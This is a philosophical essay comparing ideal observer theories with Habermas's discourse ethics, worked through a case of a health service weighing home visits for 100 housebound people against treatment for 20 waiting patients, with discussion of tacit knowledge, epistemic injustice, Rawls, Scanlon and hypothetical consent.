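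Partial experience and imagination can also help a person learn what something is like. A manager who once spent six weeks at home with a broken leg knows something about listening for a visitor at the door. The philosopher Amy Kind argues that imagination can teach people more than Paul allows, because a person can start from experiences she has had and change them step by step until they resemble an unfamiliar one. The manager could start from his six weeks and imagine that no friends phoned, that he had no date for the plaster to come off, and that other people did his shopping for years. He would probably still get some of it wrong, and he would need someone to tell him which changes to make. Experiments are needed to find out how often people get such things right.

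The most direct reply to Sobel is that we can define an ideal judge by what she knows, without saying how she came to know it. If a surgeon could put Mary's brain into the state that seeing red would have left it in, Mary would presumably know what red was like before she left the room. In the same way, an adviser might know what a first kiss is like whether she has kissed many people or no one. Gwern reports that Anton Tupa, in a 2006 doctoral thesis, went further and argued that an ideal judge could assess a life flawlessly from factual knowledge alone, because knowing what something is like isn't evaluative in any important sense. This is hard to accept for pain, but more plausible for the man with the tea, who may value being a host as well as the feeling it gives him.

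The reply about definition seems to succeed against the models in which the adviser lives the lives one by one, since those were only accounts of how she might acquire the knowledge. It doesn't answer Rosati's chameleon example, in which the chameleon already has all the knowledge and still can't choose. But Norlin notes that Rosati shows only that such a being is very hard to imagine, not that it is impossible.

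### From one person's lives to many people's

An observer of the home visits would have to know 240 possible lives, two for each of the 120 people, depending on whether the visits continue or stop. Some of the difficulties disappear when the lives belong to different people. Firth never claimed that his observer was the man with the tea, so it doesn't matter if full information would turn that man into somebody else. Rosati's complaint that the adviser may not share the person's concerns is also weaker against moral verdicts than against claims about a person's own good. A moral verdict may bind the manager whether or not he cares about it, but it would be strange if something were good for him and could never matter to him.

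The observer also has better sources, because 120 people are leading the present lives and each can correct a mistake about his own. Nobody can report on all of one person's possible lives, since that person leads only one of them. But the 120 people's reports cover only half of the 240 lives. If the visits continue, nobody will live through the Tuesdays without them, so the observer has to imagine those Tuesdays, unless other people have already lost a similar visit and can describe it.

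The observer also faces other difficulties that the adviser faced, and some are worse for her. Combining her knowledge with the man's innocence about what the visit does for him is as hard for her as it was for the adviser. If the order in which she takes in the 120 people's situations can affect her reaction, she also has to choose among the possible orders, and their number has 199 digits. She might find the tea trivial if she heard about the 20 patients first, but might not if she began with the man in his kitchen.

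Firth's theory also requires the observer to be a normal person apart from her special powers, a requirement the adviser's defenders can more easily drop. Gwern dismissed the worry about madness by saying that Sobel had treated an ideal system as though it were a human being, and that what overwhelms us needn't trouble a powerful enough mind. But an observer normal enough to mind about the tea might also be overwhelmed by 240 lives, and if we make her different enough from us to withstand them, we lose our reason to expect a human reaction from her.

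Hare's and Harsanyi's judges avoid this problem, since they add no reaction of their own and so need no settled personality.

Kawall quotes Donna Haraway's description of such perspectives as "the god-trick of seeing everything from nowhere", and Walker's question of what would stand out as important to God. He replies that good people ignore distant comets. That doesn't settle Walker's question, because nobody thinks the tea or the waiting is irrelevant in the way a distant comet is. Walker is asking how much each would matter to someone who saw both, and good people who know both well may still disagree about that.

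Kawall's point that we can predict a bat's reactions without sharing its point of view also has a limit. Bats do react, so there is something to predict. But if the description of an ideal observer fits many possible minds that would react differently, or fits none, there is no single reaction to predict. Nobody has yet proved that it fits none, but Velleman's objection gives some reason to think that it fits many, at least in cases as close as this one.

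### Why idealise?

Even if the observer is possible, why should anyone defer to her? David Enoch asks this of a whole family of theories in *Why Idealize?* (2005), and compares idealising a judge with looking after a watch. We charge the battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and we want the two to match. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would do no harm, since whatever the watch showed would be correct. Similarly, it makes sense to inform a judge if there is already a right answer for her to find, but someone who thinks the judge's reaction makes the answer right seems to have no reason to inform her first.

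Enoch considers other reasons for idealising. One is that informed desires give more plausible verdicts than actual ones, but he thinks many other theories could be made to fit our verdicts, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Another is that we ordinarily try to picture an option fully before we trust our desire for it. *On the limits of idealized values* mentions the same habit in questions such as what I would feel if I understood the situation better. Enoch answers that people do this because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that there is an independent truth about what is valuable. He accepts that a theorist who openly sets out to revise the ordinary idea of value can avoid his objection, and Sobel remarks that many of the theory's best-known defenders were doing that.

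Sobel's own, simpler answer is that a desire that rests on a false picture is, in a sense, a desire for something else. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines, which isn't available. To find out whether she wants the real one, we have to show her what it would be like. Sobel compares this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers can cleanse the taster's palate and change the order of the flavours without having any view about which flavour ought to win. He adds that a theorist who wanted to rig the result would hardly choose a judge whose preferences are so difficult to discover.

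Enoch also thinks that actual desires start with an advantage, because a person's good shouldn't be alien to her as she now is. Sobel replies that nobody feels alienated when a parent says "try it, you might like it", or when local people recommend a restaurant. This is convincing about a person's own good. But in 2009 Sobel still thought informed desire the most plausible account of well-being, while admitting that objections like his own of 1994 remained to be answered. He had explained why a perfect forecast would matter without explaining how anyone could have one.

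Part of his answer also applies to the ideal observer. If she approved of ending the visits because she thought they involved only a blood-pressure reading, she wouldn't be approving of the plan as it is. That is a good reason to inform her. But Firth also made her disinterested and dispassionate, and an accurate forecast requires neither. Someone choosing an ice cream for herself can reasonably be interested in the outcome. Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealisation have both overlooked how different its roles can be. Here it is meant to play two roles, making the observer accurate and making her fair.

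In the ice cream test, the taster has authority because the question is what she likes. In the home visits case, 120 people are in the taster's position. If they were all as fully informed as the observer, Sobel's reason for trusting an informed response would apply equally to their responses and the observer's. The observer's defender has to add that the observer, unlike them, has no stake in the result. Enoch could then ask why we discount the judgment of people with a stake. If it is because a stake makes them likely to miss what is right, then the observer only detects what is right, and the defender still has to say what makes it right.

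## Everyday background knowledge and who has access to it

Sobel's adviser had trouble learning what other lives are like. The 100 also know many things that aren't about how anything feels. They know how long a visitor can stay before it becomes awkward, which neighbour will take in a parcel, and that you can refuse a cup of tea once but not every week. They use this knowledge all the time and hardly ever think about it. Habermas argued that nobody can get at it purely by watching, and that anyone who wants to understand it has to join in, at least in thought. If he was right, an ideal observer needs more than a vivid imagination. But the participants have a limitation too, since they can't tell anyone about knowledge they have never noticed they have.

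### What people take for granted

The word "lifeworld" comes from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, which studies how things appear to the people who experience them. In *The Crisis of the European Sciences* (1936), he argued that science depends on an everyday world that scientists take for granted. One of his examples was Einstein's use of Albert Michelson's experiments on light. To use them, Einstein also had to rely on a room, apparatus and competent colleagues to read it, none of which was a subject of his physics.

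Husserl used the word "lifeworld" in two ways. In the first sense there are many lifeworlds, because what people find obvious depends on their history and culture. The second sense refers to the one world that everybody assumes they share, which is why they think they can settle their disagreements about it. The manager and the man with the tea have different ideas of what one owes a guest, but each would expect that he could explain his idea to the other.

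Alfred Schutz, who turned Husserl's idea into a sociology, described everyday knowledge as a stock of recipes. People follow a recipe for greeting a neighbour without knowing why it works, and they trust it until it fails. In *The Stranger* (1944), which he wrote after leaving Vienna for New York, Schutz considered a newcomer who lacks the group's recipes. The newcomer has to work out consciously what everyone else does without thinking, so he is slow and makes mistakes, but he also questions things that no member would think to question. Both sides of the dispute can use this account, because the outsider lacks the group's background knowledge but is often the first to notice that it exists.

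Habermas adopted the idea but thought it covered too little. His lifeworld contains not only a culture's shared interpretations but also people's loyalties to each other and their individual skills. In the home visits, these include the custom of giving guests tea, the neighbour's willingness to take in a parcel, and the care worker's ability to tell from a face at the door that something is wrong.

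In the first chapter of *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas wrote that we are completely certain of such knowledge, that it surrounds everything we say, and that we use it without being aware that we have it. He had already argued in *The Tasks of a Critical Theory of Society* that it isn't knowledge by the usual standard. A person who knows something in the strict sense can state it as a claim that others could criticise, whereas nobody on the care worker's round has ever claimed that a housebound man can still be a host. People are certain of such things because they have never questioned them, so their certainty doesn't guarantee that they are right. Some of the 100 may be equally certain that only a woman can do a carer's job, without being aware that they are assuming it.

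### Skills that people can't put into words

Other philosophers had reached a similar idea by thinking about skill. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. He rejected the view that a person acts intelligently by consulting a rule and then applying it. Consulting a rule is itself something people do well or badly, and if doing it well required consulting another rule first, they could never start. So skill can't consist in knowing rules. A witty person, for example, can make good jokes without being able to state the principles behind them.

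Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can recognise a friend's face among thousands without being able to say how. He explained this by how people direct their attention. A blind man with a stick attends to the kerb while relying on the pressure in his palm, and if he starts thinking about his palm, he loses track of the kerb. Similarly, when the care worker decides to stay a little longer, she is attending to the woman in front of her. She relies on the post, the smell of the kitchen and how long the woman took to reach the door, but she might not be able to list these for a manager.

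Habermas treats background knowledge as claims that nobody has yet made, any of which people could raise and then accept or reject. That fits the men on the building site, since "the shop is within walking distance" is an ordinary statement. It fits riding a bicycle less well, because nobody can refute riding a bicycle. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that skill is knowledge of a fact, because a cyclist knows that a certain way of moving is a way to ride. But even on their view, she knows this in a practical form and may be unable to describe it.

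The disagreement matters to discourse ethics, where only stated reasons count. If Polanyi is right, some of what the care worker knows will never become a stated reason. People may still be able to convey it in other ways. Polanyi noted that a witness who can't describe a face can often pick out the right nose and chin from a set of pictures. The service could likewise put a sensor on the wall, ring at ten o'clock, and let people say what is missing. A manager who went on the rounds for a month would also pick up some of the skill without anyone putting it into words.

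### The interpreter as virtual participant

Habermas (1984), in *The Theory of Communicative Action*, gives the main argument that watching isn't enough. He had social scientists in mind. Suppose a sociologist sees one of the 100 refuse to let the care worker into her kitchen. To say what the woman is doing, the sociologist needs to know why she refused. She might be hiding something or ashamed of the mess. The woman explains that you can't have people in a kitchen in that state.

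Habermas thinks that to understand this remark, the sociologist has to know when a listener would accept it. She can learn that only from how people in such situations respond to one another, whether with a yes, a no or an abstention. Their responses depend on reasons, so she has to bring to mind the reasons the woman could give if challenged. She can't just record these reasons as she might record the temperature of the room, because understanding reasons, according to Habermas, means understanding "why they are or are not sound". So even if she says nothing, she is already assessing what the woman said and has become a virtual participant in the conversation.

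With her remark, the woman implies that the kitchen is a mess and that it would be wrong to receive a visitor there, and she presents herself as meaning what she says. The sociologist can check by looking whether the kitchen is a mess, but not whether receiving the visitor would be wrong. On Habermas's view, she can't stay entirely neutral on that question. The people she studies are interpreters too, and neither she nor they have a monopoly on the correct interpretation. She can claim to be objective only because she reflects on what she is doing, and they could do the same.

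Thomas McCarthy, Habermas's translator, calls this a "very strong claim" in his introduction to the book. Elsewhere he objected that people can understand reasons without judging them. For example, a historian of medicine can find out why an eighteenth-century doctor bled a feverish patient by learning what doctors of the time counted as a good reason, whatever she thinks of bleeding herself. Similarly, the sociologist could learn that the woman and her neighbours think a dirty kitchen is a good reason for keeping people out, without judging whether they are right.

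Habermas has a partial reply, since he counts abstention as one of the positions a listener can take. A historian who declines to judge the doctor's reasons still treats them as open to judgment, unlike his cough. She also has to tell his better reasons from his worse ones by the standards of his time, and a list of past cases isn't enough for her to do this in a new case. Similarly, a sociologist has learned to reason as the woman does if they can answer questions such as whether she would let the care worker in if she had cleaned half the kitchen, or whether she would let in her sister instead.

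That seems right, but Habermas claimed more. The interpreter must be able to use the participants' standards, but she can do so while thinking them mistaken or having no view about them, just as a good actor can argue a character's case without agreeing with it.

Whether Firth's definition of the ideal observer is circular depends on which claim is true. His observer has to know the non-ethical facts before she reacts, including what the woman meant by her remark. If Habermas's stronger claim were true, the observer couldn't know what the woman meant without also judging whether it is wrong to receive visitors in a dirty kitchen. Her knowledge would then contain moral judgments from the start, which is the circularity Firth tried to avoid. If the weaker claim is true, the definition still works, because although the observer has to follow everyone's reasoning from the inside, she can hold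 back her approval until she has finished.

Neither claim requires the interpreter to be present. Habermas's argument concerns the attitude she has to take, and a virtual participant isn't actually taking part. The argument therefore supports imagined participation more than real participation, which is slightly awkward for Habermas, who wanted people to carry out the moral test together.

### Why participants can't simply report it

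The people affected can't write down their background knowledge, so the service can't solve the difficulty by collecting it. Habermas explains that people don't notice this knowledge until a problem disturbs it, just as it takes an earthquake to make us notice that we had thought of the ground as unshakable. Even then, they become aware of only the small part that bears on the problem. They need to keep relying on the rest while they discuss that part.

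Habermas also thinks that nobody can call up the whole background at will, and he criticises Schutz for supposing that a theorist could do it by adopting the right attitude. Descartes had proposed to doubt everything at once, and the American pragmatists answered that people can't doubt just by deciding to, because something has to make them doubt. Habermas applies this to philosophers and social scientists, whose own lifeworld is as familiar and as hard to see as anybody's. He suggests that his own theory may have become possible only because markets and bureaucracies had begun to threaten everyday life as a whole, which made its structure visible.

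Nobody asked what the visits were for until somebody proposed ending them, so a discussion of the plan is a good opportunity to find out. But the discussion has to get people thinking about what they would lose without the visits. If the manager presents the plan as a new way of monitoring blood pressure, the 100 will think about blood pressure instead. Even with a better framing, some will notice what they relied on only when it has gone, so a discussion beforehand comes too early for them.

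Somebody could also cause the disturbance on purpose. In the 1960s the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who had learned from Schutz, told his students to go home and behave like lodgers. One student asked his mother whether he might have a snack from the refrigerator, and she asked what had got into him. The families were bewildered and often angry, and began to say things that families don't normally have to say. A health service could try something milder and suspend the visits for a month in a few homes where people agreed to it. It would probably learn more than from another questionnaire, though only about what a month without visits can disturb.

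Habermas observes in *Between Facts and Norms* that background knowledge stops being background when somebody puts it into words. Once the minutes of a meeting describe the tea as a need, the care worker drinks it as part of her job, and the man may start to wonder whether she wants it. A practical discourse could save the visits but spoil some of their value. Defenders of the ideal observer could make more of the fact that she would avoid this damage, because she would know about the tea without asking.

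Moral argument also requires participants to step back from the background that gives them their advantage. Gaon (1998), in *Pluralizing Universal "Man"*, quotes Habermas as saying that they must distance themselves from "the contexts of life with which one's identity is inextricably woven". He needs this distance to keep moral questions separate from ethical ones. Gaon argues that only an abstract person with no particular attachments could achieve it. On her reading, Habermas replaced Kant's solitary reasoner with a group in discussion, but each member is still the same abstract reasoner.

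Gaon may overstate how much distance is required. Habermas also says that everyone should test a norm from their own understanding of themselves and the world. Distance could then mean a willingness to question part of one's background when somebody objects to it. The man can question whether a host must offer tea without becoming an abstract person. But Gaon has found a real tension, because what the man can contribute is the background he takes for granted, and he can't defend it to the others while he still takes it for granted.

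### Concrete others and whether people can exchange places

Seyla Benhabib, a supporter of discourse ethics, raised a related worry in *The Generalized and the Concrete Other* (1987). She wrote that we can regard another person as a generalized other, a rational being with the same rights and duties as ourselves, or as a concrete other, an individual with his own history, needs and attachments. She thought that Kohlberg and Rawls had attended only to the generalized other, and that this defeated their own purpose. They wanted people to treat like cases alike and to put themselves in one another's places. But if all I know about you is that you are a rational being like me, I can't put myself in your place or tell whether your case is like mine. Two of the 100 may both be 82, live alone and take the same tablets, while one dreads the end of the visits and the other looks forward to it.

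Benhabib's remedy was conversation, because a concrete other has to tell us who he is. She wanted moral discussion to include questions about needs and the good life, which Habermas separates from questions of justice. Gaon replies that Habermas can't weaken this separation, because he relies on it to show that some norms bind people of every culture. The health service would find it hard to keep the two kinds of question apart. How long 20 people should have to wait for treatment is a question of justice, but nobody can answer it sensibly without discussing why the visits matter to the people who get them.

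Iris Marion Young agreed that we should attend to concrete others but denied that we can take their places. In *Asymmetrical Reciprocity* (1997), a criticism of Benhabib, she argued that people's positions aren't interchangeable, because each of us has a history and relationships that the other lacks. When I try to see the world from your side, I tend to bring my own fears and hopes. One of her examples was Oregon, which in the early 1990s ranked medical treatments to decide which its public insurance would cover. According to Young, officials drew on a telephone survey in which many able-bodied people said they would rather be dead than blind or in a wheelchair. Most people who were blind or used wheelchairs thought their lives well worth living. The respondents had put themselves in other people's places as well as they could, and the result would have hurt those people.

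Young concluded that we should approach others with questions and be ready for the answers to surprise us. She compared the right sort of reciprocity to giving gifts. If you give me a book and I hand it straight back, I have refused it. I should give you something different, and probably later. The man with the tea understands this, and gives the care worker something different from the care he receives.

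Young can't mean that people never understand one another, because then asking would be as useless as imagining. A more moderate version of her argument counts heavily against Hare's archangel, who does all the exchanging alone. It counts less against Habermas, who says he wants a "nonleveling and nonappropriating" inclusion in which people remain different. But his participants still have to judge a norm from each person's perspective. If Young is right, the manager can't fully do this for the man, however long they talk. He will have to accept some of what the man tells him without seeing it for himself, so their agreement will rest partly on trust. Trust is a weaker basis than the insight Habermas described, though it may be as much as real people ever manage.

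### An injury without a name

Asking other people about their lives works only if they can answer. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes people who can't explain what is happening to them because their society lacks the concept. Her central case comes from a memoir by the journalist Susan Brownmiller. In the early 1970s Carmita Wood was working in the nuclear physics department at Cornell University, where a well-known professor repeatedly touched her and, after a Christmas party, cornered her in a lift and kissed her against her will. She started taking the stairs to avoid him. She developed pains in her back and neck, asked for a transfer, and resigned when she didn't get one. When she claimed unemployment benefit, the official asked why she had left. She couldn't find a way to describe what had happened, so she gave "personal reasons", and the claim failed.

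Wood went to Lin Farley for help, who was teaching a course at Cornell on women and work. The women in Farley's seminar compared experiences and found that all of them had been through something similar. In 1975 they planned a public meeting, and they needed a name to put on the posters for what they were protesting. They considered "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion" before somebody suggested "sexual harassment".

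Fricker calls what happened to Wood a hermeneutical injustice because a gap in shared understanding harmed her, and the gap wasn't simply bad luck. Women had played little part in the professions that supply a society with its terms, such as law and journalism, and the men in those professions had no need of a word for what happened to her. The professor also lacked the concept, but its absence suited him.

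Habermas's four conditions for a fair discussion would not have helped Wood, who might still have said "personal reasons" at a meeting that met all of them. Habermas could answer that he expects participants to revise the language in which they describe themselves, and that the seminar did this. But the women did it without the professor. If he had been there, arguing as an equal, they might well have settled on the word "flirting". So people who suspect that they have something in common may need to hold smaller discussions before everyone affected meets. The 100 would find this hard, because they are housebound and most have never met.

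The man with the tea had never noticed what the visits did for him, whereas Wood knew well that something was wrong, and it had made her ill. Rebecca Mason has argued against Fricker that women in Wood's position often understood their situation well enough, and that other people didn't. If so, officials need to listen to the words people already use. Several of the 100 may say that on Tuesdays they "have someone in". A manager who wondered why they didn't say "have my blood pressure taken" would be close to understanding what the visits do for them.

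An ideal observer would know what the professor's conduct was like for Wood and what it did to her, even without a name for it. But an official trying to estimate the observer's reaction in 1974 would have been working from a form with "personal reasons" written on it.

### Whether the people at the bottom see more

Standpoint theorists claim that people at the bottom of a social arrangement can understand it better than people at the top. The idea goes back to Marx and to Georg Lukács, who applied it to the working class, and Nancy Hartsock developed a feminist version in 1983. Subordinates have to understand their superiors in order to get by, while their superiors can afford not to notice them. Patricia Hill Collins described Black women who worked as domestic servants for white American families, and who saw those families at close quarters without belonging to them. She called them outsiders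 within. The care worker is in a similar position, since she has sat in 100 front rooms and also knows what the manager does with the forms. (People can know more than officials for plainer reasons too, as Cumbrian sheep farmers knew their own hills.)

Standpoint theorists generally deny that the advantage is automatic. They distinguish a standpoint from a social position, and say that people achieve a standpoint by working out together how their situation came about, as the women in Farley's seminar did. This answers the objection that many people at the bottom believe what those above say about them. The woman who has spent years trying not to be a nuisance hasn't achieved a standpoint just by being in that position.

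Some other objections are harder to meet. Housebound people don't all share one situation, any more than women do, and if we divide them until each group does share one, the groups become very small. Helen Longino pointed to a circularity. To decide which group sees a society most clearly, we need an account of how that society works, but taking that account from the favoured group assumes that it does see most clearly. In the home visits case, it isn't even obvious which group is most disadvantaged. The 100 depend on the service and have little say in how it runs, but the 20 have been getting nothing from it.

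Uma Narayan's more limited claim is easier to defend. People who live under an arrangement know at first hand how it affects their daily lives, but they don't necessarily understand its causes better than others do. A patient on a waiting list, for example, may know what the wait is like without knowing why the list is so long. Habermas makes a similar point about histories that present modernisation from the side of its victims. They show vividly what people lost, but they leave out the workings of the economy and the state, so the losses look like accidents. Habermas is just as critical of theorists who see only the systems. They describe an imbalance between systems where the people living through it experience a threat to who they are.

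### Finding the words and checking them

An outsider can sometimes put into words a rule that insiders follow without thinking about it. English speakers say "a lovely old wooden table", not "a wooden old lovely table", and a linguist can write out the rule they are following, though most of them have never heard of it. Habermas thought that philosophers could do similar work on arguing and judging, which he called reconstructive science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such sciences as making intuitive know-how explicit, and stresses that their results are hypotheses that may be wrong. Linguists can test a grammatical rule against speakers' judgments, and if it allows a phrase that all speakers find odd, they have to change it.

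The home visits could work the same way. A sociologist, the care worker or another of the 100 might suggest to the man that he likes being a host. He would never have thought of it himself, but he can judge better than any of them whether it is true of him. The Stanford entry defends a comparable standard for social criticism, under which participants in a practice have to verify what critics say about it.

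People may too easily confirm an interpretation of their own lives. In the 1960s Habermas used psychoanalysis as a model for freeing people from self-deception, and critics pointed out that the analyst and the patient aren't equals. A patient may accept an interpretation because the analyst seems so sure. The man depends on the service, and if a friendly person with a clipboard is obviously pleased with the idea that he loves being a host, he might agree for that reason.

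The people affected by a moral judgment know more than they can say, and they are certain of some things that are false. Somebody else may have to put what they know into words. Defenders of the participant standard therefore can't claim that these people need only a chance to report what they know, but they can claim that these people are the best available check on how others describe it, provided they can safely say no. The observer theorist can keep her definition, because an observer who followed everyone's reasons from the inside would know the background better than the people who live in it, but anyone who wants to estimate that observer's verdict will have to ask those people.

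## Must the people affected actually take part?

The health service could ask all 120 people about their lives, learn about the tea and the waiting, and then decide without them, whether or not they agreed. Discourse ethics seems to forbid this, because under it a rule is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in argument. But "could" creates a dilemma. If it is enough that people would agree in a suitable discussion, somebody has to work out what they would say, and that person seems to be doing the ideal observer's job. If they must actually agree, the outcome depends on who came to the meeting, who was tired and who was afraid of whom.

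Suppose the service holds an evening meeting in a church hall. Fourteen of the 20 patients come, and so do eleven of the 100. By the end, everyone still in the hall has agreed to the sensors. Hardly anyone would say that this makes the plan right. But if the manager sets the result aside and asks what all 120 would have said at a better meeting, he has to imagine their answers himself.

Habermas's wording became more hypothetical over time. The words "meet (or could meet)" in his 1983 discourse principle became "could" in the 1992 and 1996 versions. Yet he still required real discussion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, (U) is a reconstruction of what real people do when they test norms together, not a hypothetical test for producing norms.

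### Why Habermas wanted a real discussion

In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), Habermas called each person the last judge of their own interests, though he didn't mean that people are always right about themselves. Other people see a person's interests from their own position and tend to distort them, often without noticing, so the person's best protection is to be there and object. If the manager says that the 100 mainly want to feel safe, someone who mainly wants company can tell him so.

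Habermas still wanted people to question each other's descriptions of their interests, because we interpret our needs through values that we share and that no one can revise entirely alone. For example, another of the 100 might ask the woman who says she doesn't want to be a burden whether she thought her own mother was a burden when she used to visit her. The manager could put the same question to an imaginary version of her, but he would have to make up the answer, and only she can find out whether the question changes how she sees herself.

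A real discussion also lets people know that they have convinced one another. Even if the manager correctly predicts that all 120 would accept a rule, none of them knows that the others would. The man with the tea has no evidence that the patients ever considered his side.

The philosopher Ernst Tugendhat also wanted the people affected to take part, but for a different reason. He thought that one person can, in principle, weigh all the reasons alone but cannot consent on other people's behalf. He therefore saw participation as a way of sharing power, not of finding out what is right. Habermas objected that Tugendhat was confusing a justified norm with a fair balance between people's wills.

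Tugendhat seems to be at least partly right. Even if the manager worked out the best plan at his desk, the 120 could complain that he had imposed it on them, and better information would not answer that complaint. But a defender of the ideal observer can accept this and reply that an informed and impartial judge would also disapprove of officials who rearrange people's lives without giving them a say. Tugendhat's argument therefore supports holding the meeting, but it doesn't show that agreement at the meeting makes the plan right.

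### Agreement in imagination: Rawls and Scanlon

The best-known hypothetical agreement is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice in what he called the original position, behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their own class, talents, tastes or idea of a good life, but they do know general facts about psychology and economics. Each tries to get as much as possible of what Rawls called primary goods, such as liberties, income and the social bases of self-respect, which are useful whatever a person wants from life.

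Behind the veil nobody knows anything that sets them apart, so an argument that convinces one of them convinces them all. Rawls concluded that we can view the choice from "the standpoint of one person selected at random". The people behind the veil can't bargain, because they don't know what to bargain for. The man who would say yes at the meeting for fear of annoying the service doesn't have that fear behind the veil, because he doesn't know that he depends on the service.

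Harsanyi's judge knew that she had an equal chance of being anyone. Rawls gave his parties no probabilities, and argued that they would therefore try to make the worst position as good as possible. He meant them to choose principles for a society's main institutions, not a budget for home visits, but the case shows the effect of the veil. The parties would end the visits if the worst-off person were a patient in pain without treatment, and keep them if it were a housebound person who sees nobody. They know that people need self-respect and that dependence can damage it. But the veil hides that one man gets his self-respect from ten minutes with a teapot, so they would have to guess how much a visit contributes.

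In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) later proposed a test that people can apply without a veil. Ordinary citizens think of themselves "as if they were legislators" and ask which laws they would think it most reasonable to enact, for reasons they could reasonably expect other citizens to accept. Officials must also actually explain their reasons to the public, though the public's acceptance may still be hypothetical. Rawls limited the requirement to fundamental political questions, but a health service could borrow the idea. The manager would have to tell the man why his visits were ending, in terms he could accept, but wouldn't have to wait until he accepted them.

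In T. M. Scanlon's test, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), people also know who they are. An act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. To apply the test to the manager's rule, we ask what objection someone who relies on a visit could make to the rule, and compare it with the objection someone waiting for treatment could make to the alternatives. Scanlon compares individuals' objections without adding them up, so 100 people who each lose a little have no stronger objection than one of them would have alone.

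Because of the word "reasonably", Scanlon's test avoids some accidents of real consent. At a meeting, a stubborn man can block a fair rule, and a timid woman can let an unfair one through. On Scanlon's test, his refusal counts only if he has a good enough reason, and any good reason she has to refuse counts even if she would never mention it. The test therefore protects her better than a vote would.

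Someone still has to think of her reason. Scanlon relies largely on what he calls generic reasons, which people have because of their circumstances, whatever their individual tastes. "People who are always receiving help have reason to want to give something back" is a good candidate. A planner who had that reason on his list would treat the man with the tea well. But he probably wouldn't have it on his list unless he had once heard someone like that man describe it.

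### The exchange of 1995

Habermas and Rawls debated the original position in the *Journal of Philosophy* in March 1995. According to *Critique of Public Reason Revisited* (de Oliveira, 2000), Habermas raised three main objections, including that the original position doesn't secure the impartiality that principles of justice require.

He argued that the veil gives everyone the same perspective by taking information away. The theorist has to decide beforehand what to remove and which concepts the parties will reason with. That would be safe only if nothing people learned later could give them reason to revise those concepts. Suppose someone had set up the original position with the medical beliefs of 1900. The parties might have taken it as a general fact that invalids need quiet, and treated visitors as a risk. An invalid among them could not have corrected this from experience, because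 none of the parties knew whether he was an invalid.

In a real discourse the information stays in, and people have to deal with their differences by arguing. Habermas describes the result as an "ideally extended 'we-perspective'" (quoted in Piper, *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*), from which everybody can test a disputed norm together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he also complained that Rawls designed a just society "on the drafting table" and so took over a job that belongs to citizens.

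De Oliveira notes that Rawls devoted most of his reply to the other two objections. On this one he answered briefly that the original position is only a device, and that "you and I", meaning all citizens over time, judge whether it is a good one. He called this discussion an "omnilogue", a conversation among everyone in which a philosopher has no more authority than anybody else.

This answers the charge that a philosopher decides for everybody. One person can do the reasoning inside the device, but any citizen may reject the device or its results. The citizens who judge it also know who they are, so the man can object that its principles take no account of what he would lose. But then the justification depends on real conversation, as Habermas wanted, and Rawls says much less than Habermas about what would make that conversation fair. The two men are closer on this point than one would expect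 from the argument about the veil.

Piper doubts that Habermas's alternative will work as he promises. To take up everyone's perspective, people need insight that comes only from wide experience of other lives, such as living in another culture or working outside their own class, and one evening in a church hall won't provide it. Even people with that experience may find that some perspectives can't be combined into a single "we". A patient may come to understand exactly why the man wants his visitor, and the man may understand her pain, without either seeing how one view could include both. In that case Rawls's device at least produces an answer, though by leaving out what they disagreed about.

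### Whether the people in the imagined discussion are still the same people

In *Legitimation Crisis* (1973), Habermas had himself proposed an imagined discussion. A critic of a society could ask how its members would have interpreted their needs, and which rules they would have chosen, if they had decided these things by argument and with adequate knowledge of their circumstances. The critic might then discover interests that everyone shared but existing institutions had suppressed.

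The political theorist Steven Lukes objected in 1982 that it isn't clear who these imagined people are. If they are the actual members of the society, with their own loyalties and beliefs, we have no reason to expect them to agree. We could make them better informed and more rational until they did agree, but then they would no longer be the people who had the conflict. Suppose the manager imagines the man with the tea as fluent, unafraid and thoroughly informed about waiting lists, and finds that this man would give up his visits. The actual man might still want to keep them.

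A defender of Habermas can reply that he idealises the conditions of a discussion, not the people in it. Habermas takes this approach to truth when he describes a "weak idealization of our processes of argumentation", which we imagine continuing for as long as anyone has an objection. On this view the man stays as he is, but he gets a lift to the hall, enough time to speak and a guarantee that nobody will cut his care if he says no.

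This reply partly succeeds. But Habermas's rules of discussion exclude internal coercion as well as threats, and the woman who has spent years trying not to be a nuisance would still be under internal coercion wherever the service held the meeting. We would have to change her to make the conditions ideal. A discussion without a time limit would also change people. After ten years of it, the man might have met so many patients that he no longer wanted a visit that one of them could have had instead.

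Lukes's objection is much weaker against a real discussion than against an imagined one. If the man changes his mind because of what a patient tells him, the person who has changed is the same person who will spend Tuesdays alone. If the manager only imagines this change, the actual man loses his visitor without having changed his mind. This seems to me the best argument for actual participation, because it holds even if the manager's prediction is correct.

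Bernard Williams raised a different difficulty in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). If I ask whether a bridge will hold, anybody's correct answer will do, but when I ask what to do, I am deciding how I will act, with my own desires and commitments. Williams therefore called practical deliberation first-personal, and he denied that doing it well commits me to an impartial standpoint. The man with the tea could understand why a fair-minded participant would give up the visits and still ask why he should deliberate as that participant would.

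A real meeting doesn't remove this difficulty, because he could attend all of it and still ask the same question afterwards. Habermas can answer that Williams is right about ethical questions but not about moral ones, where nobody can treat his own commitments as beyond challenge. Habermas holds that a person who knows what is morally right knows there are no good reasons to act otherwise, but he concedes that the person may still act on other motives. So the man may agree to the rule and then write to the newspaper to save his own visit.

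### If a reason is good, does it matter who weighs it?

In the imagined practical discourse, a patient told the man that her illness had stopped her from having guests too. If that was a good reason to accept the loss of his visits, it seems just as good when the manager thinks of it in his office. Likewise, a proof in arithmetic doesn't improve when more people check it, though we may become more confident that it has no mistakes.

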